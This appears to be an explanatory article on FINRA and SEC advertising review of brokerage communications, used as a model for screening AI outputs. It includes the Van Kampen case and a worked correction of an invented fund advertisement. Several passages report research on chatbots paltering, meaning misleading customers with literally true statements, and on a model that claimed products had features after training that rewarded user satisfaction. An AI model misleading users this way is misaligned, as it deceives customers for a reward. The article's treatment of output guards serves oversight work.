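# Pre-publication compliance review in securities marketing as a template for screening AI model outputs

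## Reviewing advertisements and reviewing model outputs: the basic terms

In the United States, a qualified supervisor at a brokerage firm must approve most of the firm's advertising before it is published. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms, sets this requirement and reviews many of the approved pieces itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and brings cases of its own. Companies that run AI models have a similar task in output screening, which means checking what a model has written before it reaches the user. In both settings, the difficult texts are those that mislead without stating anything false.

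The Van Kampen Growth Fund is an early example. For most of 1996 the fund was closed to the public and held less than $400,000 in seed money from its sponsor. It returned 61.99 percent that year, and the ranking service Lipper placed it first in its category, 20 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. When the fund opened to investors in February 1997, its distributor put the return and the ranking on an advertisement called a Fact Card. Within six weeks the fund grew from 14 shareholders to 14,883 and raised about $109 million. The card did not disclose that more than half of the return came from 31 initial public offerings (IPOs) whose price jumped as soon as trading began. A few hundred shares of each had substantially raised the return of a very small fund, but could hardly affect that of a $110 million fund. These facts come from the SEC's *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and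 Alan Sachtleben* (1999), the order that settled what the SEC called the first case of its kind.

The card's fault was that it omitted the IPOs' effect on the fund's performance. The SEC did not allege that the performance data were inaccurate, a point that struck the fund lawyers in Financial Planning's *Fund Lawyers Mull Adequate Disclosure*. A reviewer could not have found the omission from the card's wording, which included a disclaimer that results might have differed had the fund been widely sold but did not mention IPOs. Alan Sachtleben, the chief investment officer, had ordered a study of the IPOs' effect in January 1997, after a press article raised the question, but he did not tell the fund's trustees or the distributor's senior officers the result.

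*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the same fault in chatbots. The researchers gave models advisory and sales roles, and in some cases gave them facts about the product that the customer could not see. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and omitted the fund's high risks. The researchers call the use of literally true statements to mislead "paltering". In a longer exchange, after a customer suggested that the risks were not really a concern, the model mentioned risk and then described the fund's opaque strategies as a source of flexibility. It is less clear whether that answer is misleading.

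Those models are old, but newer ones still leave things out. Legal experts who reviewed chatbot advice for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found it misleading, partly because it was incomplete. For instance, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a DeepSeek model listed forms for an immigration application, but an expert warned that the lists were incomplete, so the authorities might reject or deny the application.

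### Who writes, who approves and who oversees

The writer of an advertisement usually works in marketing or sales, for a firm that earns more if the advertisement succeeds. The person who approves it is a principal, who is registered and qualified to supervise. Under FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, principals are people "actively engaged in the management" of the firm's securities business, from the chief executive to the manager of a supervising office. A principal's registration must cover the product being advertised. FINRA advises, for example, that a principal registered only for mutual funds and variable insurance contracts cannot approve an advertisement for a business development company, because such a company is not a registered fund.

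The compliance department, by contrast, advises managers on the rules, helps them write procedures, trains staff and monitors what the business does. Financial firms commonly sort these roles into three lines of control. The first is the business itself, including the managers who supervise writers and salespeople. The second is compliance. The third is internal audit, which tests whether supervisors and compliance staff do their work.

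Compliance staff should not report to units that earn revenue, according to the Securities Industry Association's *White Paper on the Role of Compliance* (2005). *The Evolving Role of Compliance* (2013), from the association's successor, SIFMA, gives the reason: people without a direct financial stake are more likely to give impartial advice. But the Securities Industry Association also wanted business supervisors to make the final decision on transactions, since they tend to know more about the particular situation. The more independent reviewer may therefore know less about the facts. At Van Kampen, a senior manager in the business knew the decisive fact, and an independent reviewer would have needed some way to get it from him.

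A principal's approval does not fit neatly into this scheme. Approval is supervision, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-10* places the duty to supervise on business management, with the chief compliance officer as an adviser. On that reading, the principal belongs to the business. But FINRA also requires the chief compliance officer to be a registered principal, and a firm can give that officer supervisory duties. An older rule, FINRA's *1021. Registration Requirements*, let firms register legal, compliance and even internal audit staff as principals. So a sales manager may approve advertisements at one firm and a compliance officer may do so at another.

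Compliance officers who accept such duties also accept liability for them, although FINRA seldom charges them. Of nearly 440 actions over supervisory failures between 2018 and 2021, 28 included a charge against a chief compliance officer. Only 10 of those 28 involved an officer who was not also the firm's chief executive or president.

Job titles are therefore a poor guide to independence. Here, second-line review means a check by someone other than the people who wrote the material and gain from its use. A review by a compliance officer with no stake in the sale qualifies, but one by a sales manager whose own team wrote the piece does not. Either person can still give a valid approval, because the approval clause in FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the main rule on advertising, requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal" but does not require independence.

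FINRA's staff are independent of the firm, but they often review an advertisement only after it has been published. According to FINRA's *Advertising Regulation*, the regulator's Advertising Regulation Department sends the firm a written review of every communication it submits. A principal must approve each piece before the firm files it, so the department is always the second reviewer. FINRA allows firms to file most mutual fund advertising up to 10 business days after first use, by which time investors may have acted on it. Firms in their first year must file widely published material at least 10 business days before first use, and FINRA can also require advance filing from a firm that has departed from the standards.

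### Three categories of communication

How much review a text receives depends mainly on who gets it. Until 2013, FINRA's rules had six categories of communications, including advertisements, sales literature and public appearances. *Regulatory Notice 12-29* reduced them to three.

A retail communication is written material that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A retail investor is anyone who is not an institution, whether or not they have an account at the firm. A principal must approve the material before the firm uses or files it, whichever comes first, though a current proposal would end mandatory approval. FINRA already exempts posts in interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. It also exempts material that another firm has filed and for which FINRA has issued a favourable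 letter, provided the firm using it makes no material changes.

Correspondence is written material that goes to 25 or fewer retail investors in the same period. The firm must have written procedures for reviewing it but doesn't have to read every message before it is sent. Instead, the firm trains its staff, monitors what they send and follows up on problems.

An institutional communication goes only to institutions such as banks, insurers and large retirement plans. A firm cannot treat a communication as institutional if it has reason to believe that the text will reach retail investors. The firm designs its own procedure for review by a principal. If that procedure does not require review of every institutional communication before use, the firm must provide the same kind of training and surveillance as for correspondence. The general content rules, including the ban on misleading omissions,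 apply in all three categories, and FINRA can spot-check any firm's written communications.

FINRA advised in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages may belong to any of the three categories, depending on the nature and number of the recipients. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* offers a more specific reading, in which a single conversation between a chatbot and a retail investor is probably correspondence, and a standard answer sent to more than 25 such investors in a month is probably a retail communication. The threshold of 25 made sense when each letter took an employee some time to write. If this reading is right, a firm needs a principal's approval to send one stock answer to ten thousand customers, but may not need it if a model words the same answer afresh for each of them.

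Investment advisers, who are paid for advice and do not execute trades as brokers do, fall under a separate SEC regulation, the Marketing Rule. It requires advertising to be fair and balanced but does not require a principal to approve it. The SEC (2024) charged the adviser Twenty Acre Capital under this rule for advertising one investor's 44.8 percent return as the fund's own. The fund had lost 5.7 percent, according to *Unrepresentative Returns*, an account of the case by the law firm Proskauer.

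### The parts of output screening

In the simplest form of output screening, a generator, usually a large language model, drafts a response to the user's prompt, and a second program reads the draft and determines what happens to it. The second program may be a classifier, which returns a label or a score, or a critic, a model that checks the draft against a written standard and reports faults. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues used a critic for measurement. They gave another OpenAI model written definitions of paltering and three other faults, and had it mark which ones each answer contained.

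Training can affect a generator's statements much as a commission can affect a salesperson's. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, as a shopping assistant before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it said in 20.9 percent of cases before this training, and in 84.5 percent after it, that the product had the feature. In a separate test, other models paltered more and showed more of the other faults when they were instructed to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, as a salesperson does.

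The screening program can release a draft, revise it, block it or refer it to a person. The research assistant in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) uses the first three actions, according to severity: it approves a clean report, rewrites one with a fault it can repair, and blocks prohibited content. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reviews each step an AI agent proposes and chooses between executing it, referring it to a person and refusing it. A principal has much the same options, but can send a draft back to its writer for revision, whereas the research assistant's guard rewrites the text itself, so the new wording gets no independent review.

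The information a screening program receives matters as much as its capabilities. In the basic mathematical model of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a guard receives the prompt and the output and returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass), and a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. That definition suits a ban on printing a password but fits the Fact Card poorly, because the same words would have been acceptable for a fund that had earned its 61.99 percent in a repeatable way. Whether a chatbot's reply amounts to investment advice depends on the whole dialogue and the user's intent, according to *Between the Lines* (2026), so checking single messages is not enough.

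### Catch rate, escape rate and false alarm rate

Three rates measure how well a review works, whether a person or a program does it. The catch rate is the share of violating items that the review stops or corrects. The escape rate is the share of released items that still violate the standard. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the review wrongly flags. The table gives an invented example of 100 drafts, in which the firm drops every draft the reviewer flags.

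| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating drafts | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Acceptable drafts | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| All drafts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The escape rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent, so 95 percent of what the firm publishes meets the standard. But the reviewer caught only 1 of the 5 violating drafts, a catch rate of 20 percent, and wrongly flagged 19 of the 95 acceptable ones, also 20 percent. Pulling every fifth draft unread would do as well on average. The escape rate is low despite this because the writers made few mistakes. Only 5 percent of the drafts violated the standard before review, the same share as among the released drafts.

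Now suppose a much better reviewer works with careless writers, and 40 drafts in 100 violate the standard. This reviewer stops 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags only 6 of the 60 acceptable drafts. The catch rate is 90 percent. Yet 4 of the 58 released pieces are violations, an escape rate of about 7 percent, which is worse than the first reviewer's. In general, if *p* is the share of drafts that violate the standard, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, and the firm drops whatever the reviewer flags, then

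escape rate = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Correcting flagged drafts changes the calculation slightly. If the writers in the first example repaired the flagged drafts and the firm published all 100, the escape rate would be 4 percent.

A catch rate can also be misleading on its own. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard that blocks everything is sound and has a catch rate of 100 percent, but its false alarm rate is also 100 percent. Passing everything makes a guard permissive, but its catch rate is then zero.

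All three rates depend on someone being able to tell which items violate the standard. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to judge chatbot answers for paltering and the three other faults, with ten people judging each question. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The participants saw only the conversation, without the product facts given to the model, which may explain part of the disagreement. A principal who has the Fact Card but has never heard of the IPO study is in the same position.

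The escape rate is the easiest of the three to estimate, because a firm or regulator can carefully reread a sample of published pieces. FINRA's second reading is similar for the types of material that firms must file. Estimating the catch rate also requires a count of the violating drafts that the reviewer stopped. FINRA requires firms to keep each retail communication they use, with the name of the approving principal and the date, but its advertising rule does not require a log of rejected drafts. Researchers can instead estimate the catch rate with a planted-error test, inserting known faults into the material and counting how many the reviewer finds.

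## What counts as a misleading communication

The content section of FINRA's Rule 2210 opens with six general standards, then sets specific requirements for certain content, such as fund returns, comparisons and testimonials. A reviewer can check the specific requirements fairly mechanically, but the difficult cases usually depend on the general standards.

### FINRA's general standards

Every communication must be "fair and balanced" and must give investors a sound basis for evaluating the facts. A firm that describes an investment's potential benefits must also address its risks. The text must also be consistent with the uncertainty of prices, dividends and yields. An advertisement that calls a fund's payments dependable breaks this standard if the fund can cut them.

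The rule bars a firm from omitting a material fact or qualification only if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A card that advertised the Van Kampen fund's return had to mention the IPOs, though a notice that gave only the fund's name and address could have left them out.

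FINRA also bars any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim. A claim is promissory if it treats an uncertain result as assured, and unwarranted if the firm lacks support for it, even if it later proves true. A separate sentence forbids a firm to publish anything it knows, or has reason to know, is untrue or misleading, but the first ban does not mention knowledge. A principal who approved a card like Van Kampen's without having heard of the IPO study would therefore still have approved a misleading communication.

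Two of the standards concern presentation. A firm may put information in a footnote only if that placement would not hinder an investor's understanding, so an accurate and complete disclosure can still violate the standard because of where it appears. The firm must also consider who will read the communication and provide explanations suited to them. A page that is acceptable for pension fund managers may mislead people who have only held savings accounts.

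The last general standard bars firms from predicting or projecting performance and from implying that past performance will recur. The ban protects investors who may not understand the limits of a projection, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), which carries FINRA's own explanation of the rule. Until February 2027 the rule has three exceptions:

- illustrations of mathematical principles, such as a calculator that shows what savings would grow to at a rate the user assumes, provided it does not predict how likely that rate is;
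- interactive tools that simulate the likelihood of various investment outcomes;
- price targets in research reports on shares or bonds, provided the target has a reasonable basis and the report discloses the valuation method and the risks.

Reviewers cannot always tell that a figure is a projection. Managers of private funds often advertise an internal rate of return, an annualised figure that accounts for when money went in and came out. If the fund still holds some of its investments, the figure depends on an estimate of their value, and FINRA's guidance treats such a figure as a prohibited projection. Several industry commenters argued in 2026 that it is actual performance. FINRA (2026) replied in a letter to the SEC, saying only that it would consider further guidance. A reviewer who reads "18 percent a year" in a brochure cannot tell from those words whether the fund has sold its holdings.

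The specific requirements turn some of these standards into items a reviewer can check. A retail communication that compares two investments must disclose all material differences between them, such as costs, insurance and the risk of losing principal. A firm cannot advertise only its profitable recommendations. If it refers to past recommendations, it must provide or offer a list of every recommendation of the same type over at least the preceding year. An advertisement that gives a mutual fund's returns must include standardized performance figures, the maximum sales charge and the fund's annual expense ratio before any fee waivers. In print, these figures must appear in a prominent box that contains little else.

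### The SEC's prohibitions for investment advisers

The Marketing Rule lists seven general prohibitions in paragraph 206(4)-1(a). The law firm Pickard Djinis and Pisarri (2021) outlined the first four for a compliance workshop. An adviser's advertisement may not contain an untrue statement or omission of material fact, or a material statement of fact that the adviser does not reasonably believe it can substantiate. It also may not include information reasonably likely to lead a client to a false or misleading inference about the adviser, or describe potential benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the risks. The other three, in the SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), cover unfair selection of past advice, unfair selection of results or time periods, and anything else that is materially misleading.

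Most of this overlaps with FINRA's standards, but the substantiation requirement adds to them. According to a client alert from the law firm Chapman, the adviser needs a reasonable basis for believing that it will be able to substantiate the statement "upon demand by the Commission". The SEC does not have to show that the statement is false, so an adviser that advertises without evidence that nine in ten clients would recommend it has broken the rule even if the claim is true. A reviewer inside the firm can likewise ask the writer for evidence and strike the claim if the writer has none.

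FINRA Rule 2210 has no general clause requiring firms to be able to support their factual claims, though FINRA can treat an unsupported claim as "unwarranted". The rule expressly requires a reasonable basis for recommendations and price targets, and firms must keep a record of the source of any statistical table, chart or graph. These express requirements don't cover a factual boast in the body of an advertisement, so a principal has to decide how much support to ask for.

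The prohibition on misleading inferences comes closest to covering the paltering that Liang and colleagues recorded in chatbots, because it applies even when each statement is true. Applying it means predicting what a reader will conclude. In its rules on testimonials, the SEC suggested that an adviser could periodically question a sample of the investors a promoter had approached on its behalf, to assess whether the promoter's statements complied. The SEC also required investors to receive disclosures about a testimonial at the same time as the testimonial, because it reasoned that many of these disclosures would be less effective if they came later.

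### The 2026 amendment on projections

On 15 October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception to FINRA's ban on projections, according to *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026). From 1 February 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*, a brokerage firm may state the projected performance or targeted return of a security, a portfolio or an investment strategy. A projection estimates future performance, usually from historical data and assumptions, while a targeted return is a goal, such as earning 8 percent a year. FINRA applies the same conditions to both because investors may not understand the difference.

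*Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) sets out three conditions. The firm must adopt written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its intended audience. It must give that audience enough information to understand the figure's criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. It must also keep records of the figure's source. The general standards still apply.

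The audience condition rules out most mass advertising because, FINRA reasoned, a firm addressing the general public could not form any expectation about its readers' finances. A firm may sort investors into categories instead of examining each recipient, but an investor's interest in high returns is not enough to make a projection relevant, according to the SEC's notice. Individual investors can still receive projections. State securities regulators wanted to allow this only when the firm was recommending an investment, and wanted firms' procedures to ensure that retail recipients had the expertise to understand the figures, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*. FINRA rejected the recommendation limit and left the expertise requirement out of the rule, though it said it intends projections to go only to investors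 with such expertise and the resources to analyse them.

FINRA had been working towards this exception since 2017. A 2023 version would have limited projections to institutions and certain wealthy or knowledgeable investors. SEC staff approved it in July 2024, but the Commission suspended the approval a week later. The version that FINRA filed in February 2026 would allow projections to reach a wider audience, which brings it closer to the Marketing Rule. Unlike that rule, it would not allow back-tested performance, meaning the results a strategy would have had in years when nobody was using it.

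### The dispute over a reasonable basis

The February filing contained safeguards that the final version lacks. A firm would have needed a reasonable basis for the criteria and assumptions behind a projection, and written records supporting them. It would also have had to disclose whether the projection was net of expected fees and why actual results might differ. FINRA called the reasonable-basis requirement "foundational" and warned that without it projections could be based on guesswork.

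Industry groups objected that the requirement duplicated existing standards, and that firms often lack the data to assess projections made by others, such as a fund's sponsor. On 30 June FINRA withdrew the requirement and both disclosures, and added the duty to record a figure's source. It said that the general standards give equivalent protection, and that it had found no case in which a projection without a reasonable basis could comply with them. It also thought the two prescribed disclosures might be too narrow, since the general standards might require different ones in different communications. The Investment Company Institute (2026), the fund industry's trade association, strongly supported the amended proposal.

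The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, asked the SEC to reject the proposal. In a letter of 24 July, PIABA (2026) pointed out that Rule 2210 already requires a reasonable basis for price targets and recommendations, on top of the general standards, so FINRA had decided several times that those standards were not enough. PIABA also argued that keeping the deleted requirements would not burden firms if they were redundant, and that investors needed them if they were not. It added that without records of the assumptions, neither regulators nor investors could test whether a projection had been reasonable.

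The SEC largely accepted the reasons FINRA had given before PIABA wrote. According to Gayed, the SEC thought that the general standards and the source records together effectively require a firm to substantiate its figures. Gayed accepts part of that argument but would have kept the fee disclosure.

PIABA's dilemma answers the complaint about duplication well. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about other people's projections, where the burden on firms is real. But FINRA did loosen its position on those projections. In February it expected a firm using an outside model to obtain enough information to form a reasonable basis for the model's assumptions. By June it expected the firm to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supported the projection, without generally verifying every assumption. It is hard to call the June standard equivalent protection. A principal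 also learns little about whether a fund sponsor's assumptions were sound from a record that the sponsor supplied the figure.

The fee disclosure matters because fees reduce what an investor ends up with. Suppose a strategy targets 8 percent a year before fees of 1.5 percentage points. If it meets the target, $10,000 grows in ten years to about $21,600 before fees, but only about $18,800 after them. Under the February version, a reviewer could have seen at once that a draft didn't say whether its figure was before or after fees, whereas under the final version the reviewer has to decide whether that omission would mislead the draft's audience.

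### What a reviewer needs in order to see a violation

Different violations take different evidence to establish, which affects how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Some are visible in the text alone. A reviewer who knows the rules can see that a fund advertisement lacks an expense ratio, that a comparison with a bank account omits deposit insurance, or that a sentence guarantees a profit. A second reviewer applying the same rules to the same page should usually reach the same conclusion.

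Reviewers need outside facts to detect other violations. They can't tell from the page alone whether a figure is supported, and they need the fund's longer record to see whether a return was measured from an unusually favourable start date. The Fact Card and the return that Twenty Acre Capital advertised both fall into this category.

In a third group, whether a communication is misleading depends on its audience and the overall impression it gives. Every sentence may be accurate and every required disclosure present, but the intended readers may still form a false belief, perhaps because the benefits are in the headline and the risks are in a footnote. To judge such a piece, a reviewer needs to know who will receive it and what they already understand. Two competent reviewers may disagree, and more documents will not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

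Here, a violation is subtle if a reviewer cannot establish it from the text alone and needs either outside facts or knowledge of the audience and the overall impression. The term does not describe how much harm the violation does. A guarantee of profit, for example, can ruin people but is easy to spot. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's answers. A reviewer can see that a reply about a fund mentions no risks, but needs outside facts to tell whether the fund is unusually risky.

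The groups overlap in borderline cases. An experienced reviewer may suspect a return measured from March 2020, when share prices had just crashed, but still needs the longer record to know whether that start date makes the fund look better than it should. The violation therefore counts as subtle.

Rule-makers can also make subtle violations visible by requiring disclosures. When a fund advertisement that quotes a return must also show standardized returns, readers can compare a flattering period with less flattering ones. FINRA's decision to drop the fee disclosure for projections makes subtle violations harder to see.

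### A marked-up advertisement

The following 60-word advertisement is invented, as are the fund, the firm and all the figures. A CD (certificate of deposit) is a bank deposit that pays a fixed rate for a fixed term.

> Retired? Your savings deserve better than a bank CD. The Alder Ridge Income Fund has returned 9.8% a year since March 2020 and pays a steady 7% income. You'll never have to worry about outliving your money. Nine in ten of our clients would recommend us. Past performance does not guarantee future results. Call Marlow Securities today to learn more.

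The fund holds high-dividend shares and high-yield bonds, and can lose value. The firm plans to mail the advertisement to retired customers whose CDs are about to mature.

| Words in the advertisement | Fault | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "better than a bank CD" | The comparison omits deposit insurance and the risk of losing principal | The text |
| "returned 9.8% a year" | The standardized returns and the expense ratio are missing | The text |
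| "steady" | Presents uncertain payments as dependable | The text |
| "never have to worry about outliving your money" | Promises a result that nobody can assure | The text |
| "since March 2020" | Starts just after a crash; the fund returned 5.1% a year over ten years | Outside facts: the fund's full record |
| "7% income" | Only 4 of the 7 percentage points are income; the rest is investors' own capital | Outside facts: a breakdown of the payments |
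| "Nine in ten of our clients" | The firm surveyed 40 clients, whom its salespeople had picked | Outside facts: the survey and its method |
| "Retired? Your savings deserve better" | Invites people used to insured deposits to move their savings, without explaining what changes | Audience: the mailing list and the recipients' experience |
| The whole advertisement | Makes the fund look like a deposit with a higher rate | Overall impression: how a recipient would read it |

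Five of the nine faults are subtle. The sentence about past performance is true but corrects none of them. It does not mention that the fund can lose money, and it follows a promise of lifelong security.

Suppose the principal has only the text and corrects the four faults visible in it. Adding the standardized returns also reveals that the start date was flattering, because 5.1 percent now appears near 9.8 percent. The claims about income and client satisfaction remain. The impression that the fund is a kind of savings account might also remain, depending on how prominently the principal adds the missing facts about insurance and risk.

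A full correction could read as follows, with the middle paragraph set in a box.

> The Alder Ridge Income Fund invests in high-dividend shares and high-yield bonds. Its share price and monthly payments can fall, and you could lose money. The fund is not a bank deposit, and no government agency insures it. Over the past year it paid out 7% of its share price, but only 4 percentage points of that were income. The other 3 were investors' own money. Average annual returns to 30 September 2026 were 3.9% over one year, 4.3% over five and 5.1% over ten. Annual expenses are 1.1%, and there is no sales charge. Past performance does not guarantee future results. Returns and share values fluctuate, so when you sell, your shares may be worth more or less than you paid. Current performance may be lower or higher than the figures shown here. Our website has the latest month-end figures. Before investing,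 consider the fund's objectives, risks, charges and expenses. Its prospectus contains this and other information. Call Marlow Securities for a copy and read it carefully.

The new version is about two and a half times as long, and most of the added words are disclosures. It drops the survey, because a better one might not give the same result, and the comparison with CDs, because that would have required a full list of the differences. It keeps the two facts a CD holder most needs, which are that the fund can lose money and that no government agency insures it. To write the new version, the principal needed the payment breakdown from the fund's accountants, and the survey method and mailing list from the marketing staff whose work was under review.

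## How a principal approves a communication before use

Marlow Securities, the invented firm in the last example, wants to mail its advertisement for the Alder Ridge Income Fund to 4,000 retired customers on 2 November. The firm must get a principal's approval, keep certain records and, because the advertisement promotes a mutual fund, send a copy to FINRA. Firms design the rest of the procedure themselves, so the steps in the table are one plausible version.

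| Step | What goes in | What someone decides | Record that Rule 2210 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Draft, sources, planned date of first use | Whether the reviewer has enough to start | Source of any chart, table or illustration |
| Classification | Audience and product | Category, suitable principal, duty to file | None |
| Check and changes | Draft and supporting documents | What the writer must change | None |
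| Approval | Final draft | Whether the firm may use it | Principal's name and date of approval |
| Use | Approved piece | When to send it, and to whom | A copy and the date of first use |
| Filing | Copy, date of first use, details of the approval | Whether FINRA asks for changes | The filing itself |
| Withdrawal | Outdated figures or an objection from FINRA | Whether to revise the piece or stop using it | Date of last use |

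### From draft to approval

The marketing department submits the draft. A good submission form asks for the evidence behind each claim, such as a client survey, although FINRA does not require the writer to give it to the principal. The firm must record sources for charts and tables but not for sentences, so it could archive the sentence "nine in ten clients would recommend us" without recording a source, but would have to record one if a designer put the same figure in a pie chart.

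Someone then classifies the draft by audience and product. A mailing to 4,000 retail investors is a retail communication. The product determines which principals are qualified to approve the draft and whether the firm must file it. For research reports, the approver can instead be a supervisory analyst, a specialist FINRA has approved for that work. A classification mistake affects every later step. If a branch office labelled the mailing as correspondence, nobody would have to read it before it went out.

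The principal compares the draft with the content standards and asks the writer for changes. In the Alder Ridge advertisement, the changes affected almost every sentence, so the principal needs to read the whole second draft, not only the requested edits. A writer who shortens the text to make room for the standardized returns might cut the sentence about losing money. Rule 2210 does not set a number of revision rounds or require a record of them.

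The principal must approve the advertisement before Marlow mails or files it, whichever comes first. If Marlow files it in early October to get FINRA's comments in advance, the principal must approve it before that filing and cannot rely on FINRA's staff to find its faults. A principal must also approve any piece before a firm files it voluntarily, even if the piece would not otherwise need a principal's approval.

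The firm does not have to record what the principal read besides the draft, or why the principal considered the claims fair. Someone examining the archive later can see who approved the Alder Ridge advertisement but may not be able to tell whether that person saw the survey.

### Filing and keeping the piece

Marlow must file the advertisement within 10 business days of first use. The same deadline applies to retail communications about exchange-traded funds, variable insurance products, certain mortgage-backed securities and structured products, whose returns depend on something such as a share index.

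The firm must instead file two kinds of retail communication at least 10 business days before first use and withhold them until it has made any changes FINRA specifies. The first kind concerns security futures, which are futures contracts on individual shares or narrow share indexes. The second is fund advertising with a ranking or comparison in a category that is not generally published or that the fund company or an affiliate created. The firm must also file the data behind such a ranking, which the filing rules do not require for other claims. Lipper's ranking of the Van Kampen fund would probably not fall under this requirement today, because an outside service published it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let firms file self-made rankings after first use as well.

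Firms file through an online system, and FINRA's *Advertising Regulation Electronic Files (AREF) System Navigation Guide* (2026) describes each field of the form. Marlow uploads the advertisement and enters the date of first use, the products and whether it is waiting for FINRA's letter. It also enters the principal's registration number, title and date of approval. The system validates the number and checks the form for completeness, flagging any errors. The firm can use an optional field to explain how it will use the advertisement, and can attach supporting documents in another section. But for an ordinary fund advertisement, a firm can complete the form without submitting evidence for any of the claims.

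The regular fee is $300 for the first ten pages and $10 for each additional page, according to FINRA's *How to File Communications with Advertising Regulation*. A firm can pay $600, plus $50 for each page after the tenth, to request an answer within three business days.

Rule 2210 sets no expiry date for an approval, although the facts in a communication can go out of date. The Alder Ridge advertisement gives returns up to 30 September 2026, so a careful firm would set a date after which nobody may use it without a new approval. When Marlow withdraws the advertisement, it records the date of last use and keeps the record for at least three years, the period set by the SEC's Rule 17a-4(b).

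### Pieces that skip a step

Rule 2210 exempts some retail communications from approval before use, and a single event can include both exempt and non-exempt communications. FINRA gives the example of an online meeting with more than 25 retail investors. A salesperson can answer a live question by drawing a diagram of how a bond differs from a share without a principal approving the drawing in advance. But a principal must approve a file promoting a new mutual fund before the salesperson posts it in the meeting's chat, and the firm must submit the file to FINRA.

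On social media the distinction is harder to apply. FINRA requires approval of long-lasting "static" content but exempts real-time "interactive" content. A single post can fit both categories, because its author may be the only person who can change it, while other users comment on it and share it in real time. FINRA now concedes that the line has blurred and that risk depends more on other factors, such as whether an unqualified paid promoter wrote the post.

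The exemption for material that promotes nothing covers communications such as a commentary on the day's market or an explanation of how a retirement account works. It also covers an employer pension plan's notice to its members that it is replacing one fund with another. If the brokerage firm adds the new fund's performance or a promotional headline, the notice generally loses its exemption, unless pension law requires the added information. The firm must record who prepared or distributed each retail communication that no principal approved in advance.

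Many firms can use a single approval when they all sell the same fund. If the fund's distributor files a brochure and FINRA replies that it appears consistent with the standards, other brokerage firms can give the brochure to their customers without their own principals' approval, provided they do not materially alter it and they follow any conditions in FINRA's letter. Each firm must keep a copy of the letter and the name of the firm that filed the brochure. This saves the other firms from repeating the review, but any fault that the distributor and FINRA both missed reaches the customers of every firm that uses the brochure.

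The exclusion for templates removes only the duty to file, so a principal must still approve each new version. Once a firm has filed a fund fact sheet, it can update the statistics each quarter without filing again. It can also add text from the fund's regulatory documents, and it can describe market events during the period or factual changes in the fund's holdings as long as it makes no predictions.

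Fund companies often sell each fund in several share classes, which charge different fees. If the fact sheets follow the same format, a company can file the sheets for every class of one fund and then for only one class of each other fund. A company with ten funds, each sold in four classes, would file 13 fact sheets instead of 40.

A firm also does not have to refile a piece after an immaterial change. FINRA's examples include a new colour scheme, a fund's new name, an added line with its ten-year return and a layout for phones. The last example is slightly at odds with the standard on prominence, because on a phone the paragraph about losing money may appear several screens below the fund's return, and only the firm's own staff could notice.

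### What FINRA's letter tells the firm

In the review letter that follows each filing, FINRA generally tells the firm that the piece appears consistent with the standards, that it needs revision, or that the firm should not use it, according to FINRA's *New and Pending Member Firms*. If the piece needs revision, FINRA lists the necessary changes, and in an egregious case it tells the firm to stop using the piece.

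FINRA's *Advertising Regulation Department Review Letter* (2019) gives a favourable verdict on a seven-page report in one sentence: "The communication submitted appears consistent with applicable standards." A note adds that FINRA assumes the communication does not omit or misstate any fact or offer an opinion without a reasonable basis. The firm may say that FINRA reviewed the report, but not that FINRA approved it.

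That assumption excludes many subtle violations from the review. The violation in the Fact Card was an omission, but if Van Kampen's distributor had received such a letter for the card, FINRA would have assumed that it omitted nothing. FINRA's analysts can still catch faults visible in the text, and they may question a claim that looks doubtful. But a clean letter is weak evidence that the facts behind a piece are complete, even though other firms may rely on that letter when they use the piece.

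When FINRA asks for revisions, the firm must make them before using the piece, but it does not have to show FINRA the revised version. Until 2025, a firm that wanted confirmation had to file the revised version as a new piece and pay again. Otherwise, FINRA generally needed an examination or investigation to find out whether the firm had made the changes.

In July 2025, FINRA began a pilot programme that let firms upload revised versions of communications it had questioned, free of charge. More than half of the eligible firms took part, and FINRA has since made the programme permanent. According to the *Advertising Regulation Voluntary Revised Communication Program FAQ*, a firm has 45 calendar days from the date of FINRA's letter to upload one revision per filing, and can change only what FINRA questioned. It must resolve every concern to receive a favourable letter.

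The programme makes corrections much easier to check, but only for firms that choose to take part, and those firms may be the most likely to make the changes properly anyway. A firm that rewrites the whole piece doesn't qualify, even though a rewrite is sometimes the better correction. The programme also doesn't help customers who received the original version, which for most filings was already in use when the firm submitted it.

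### When FINRA requires filing in advance

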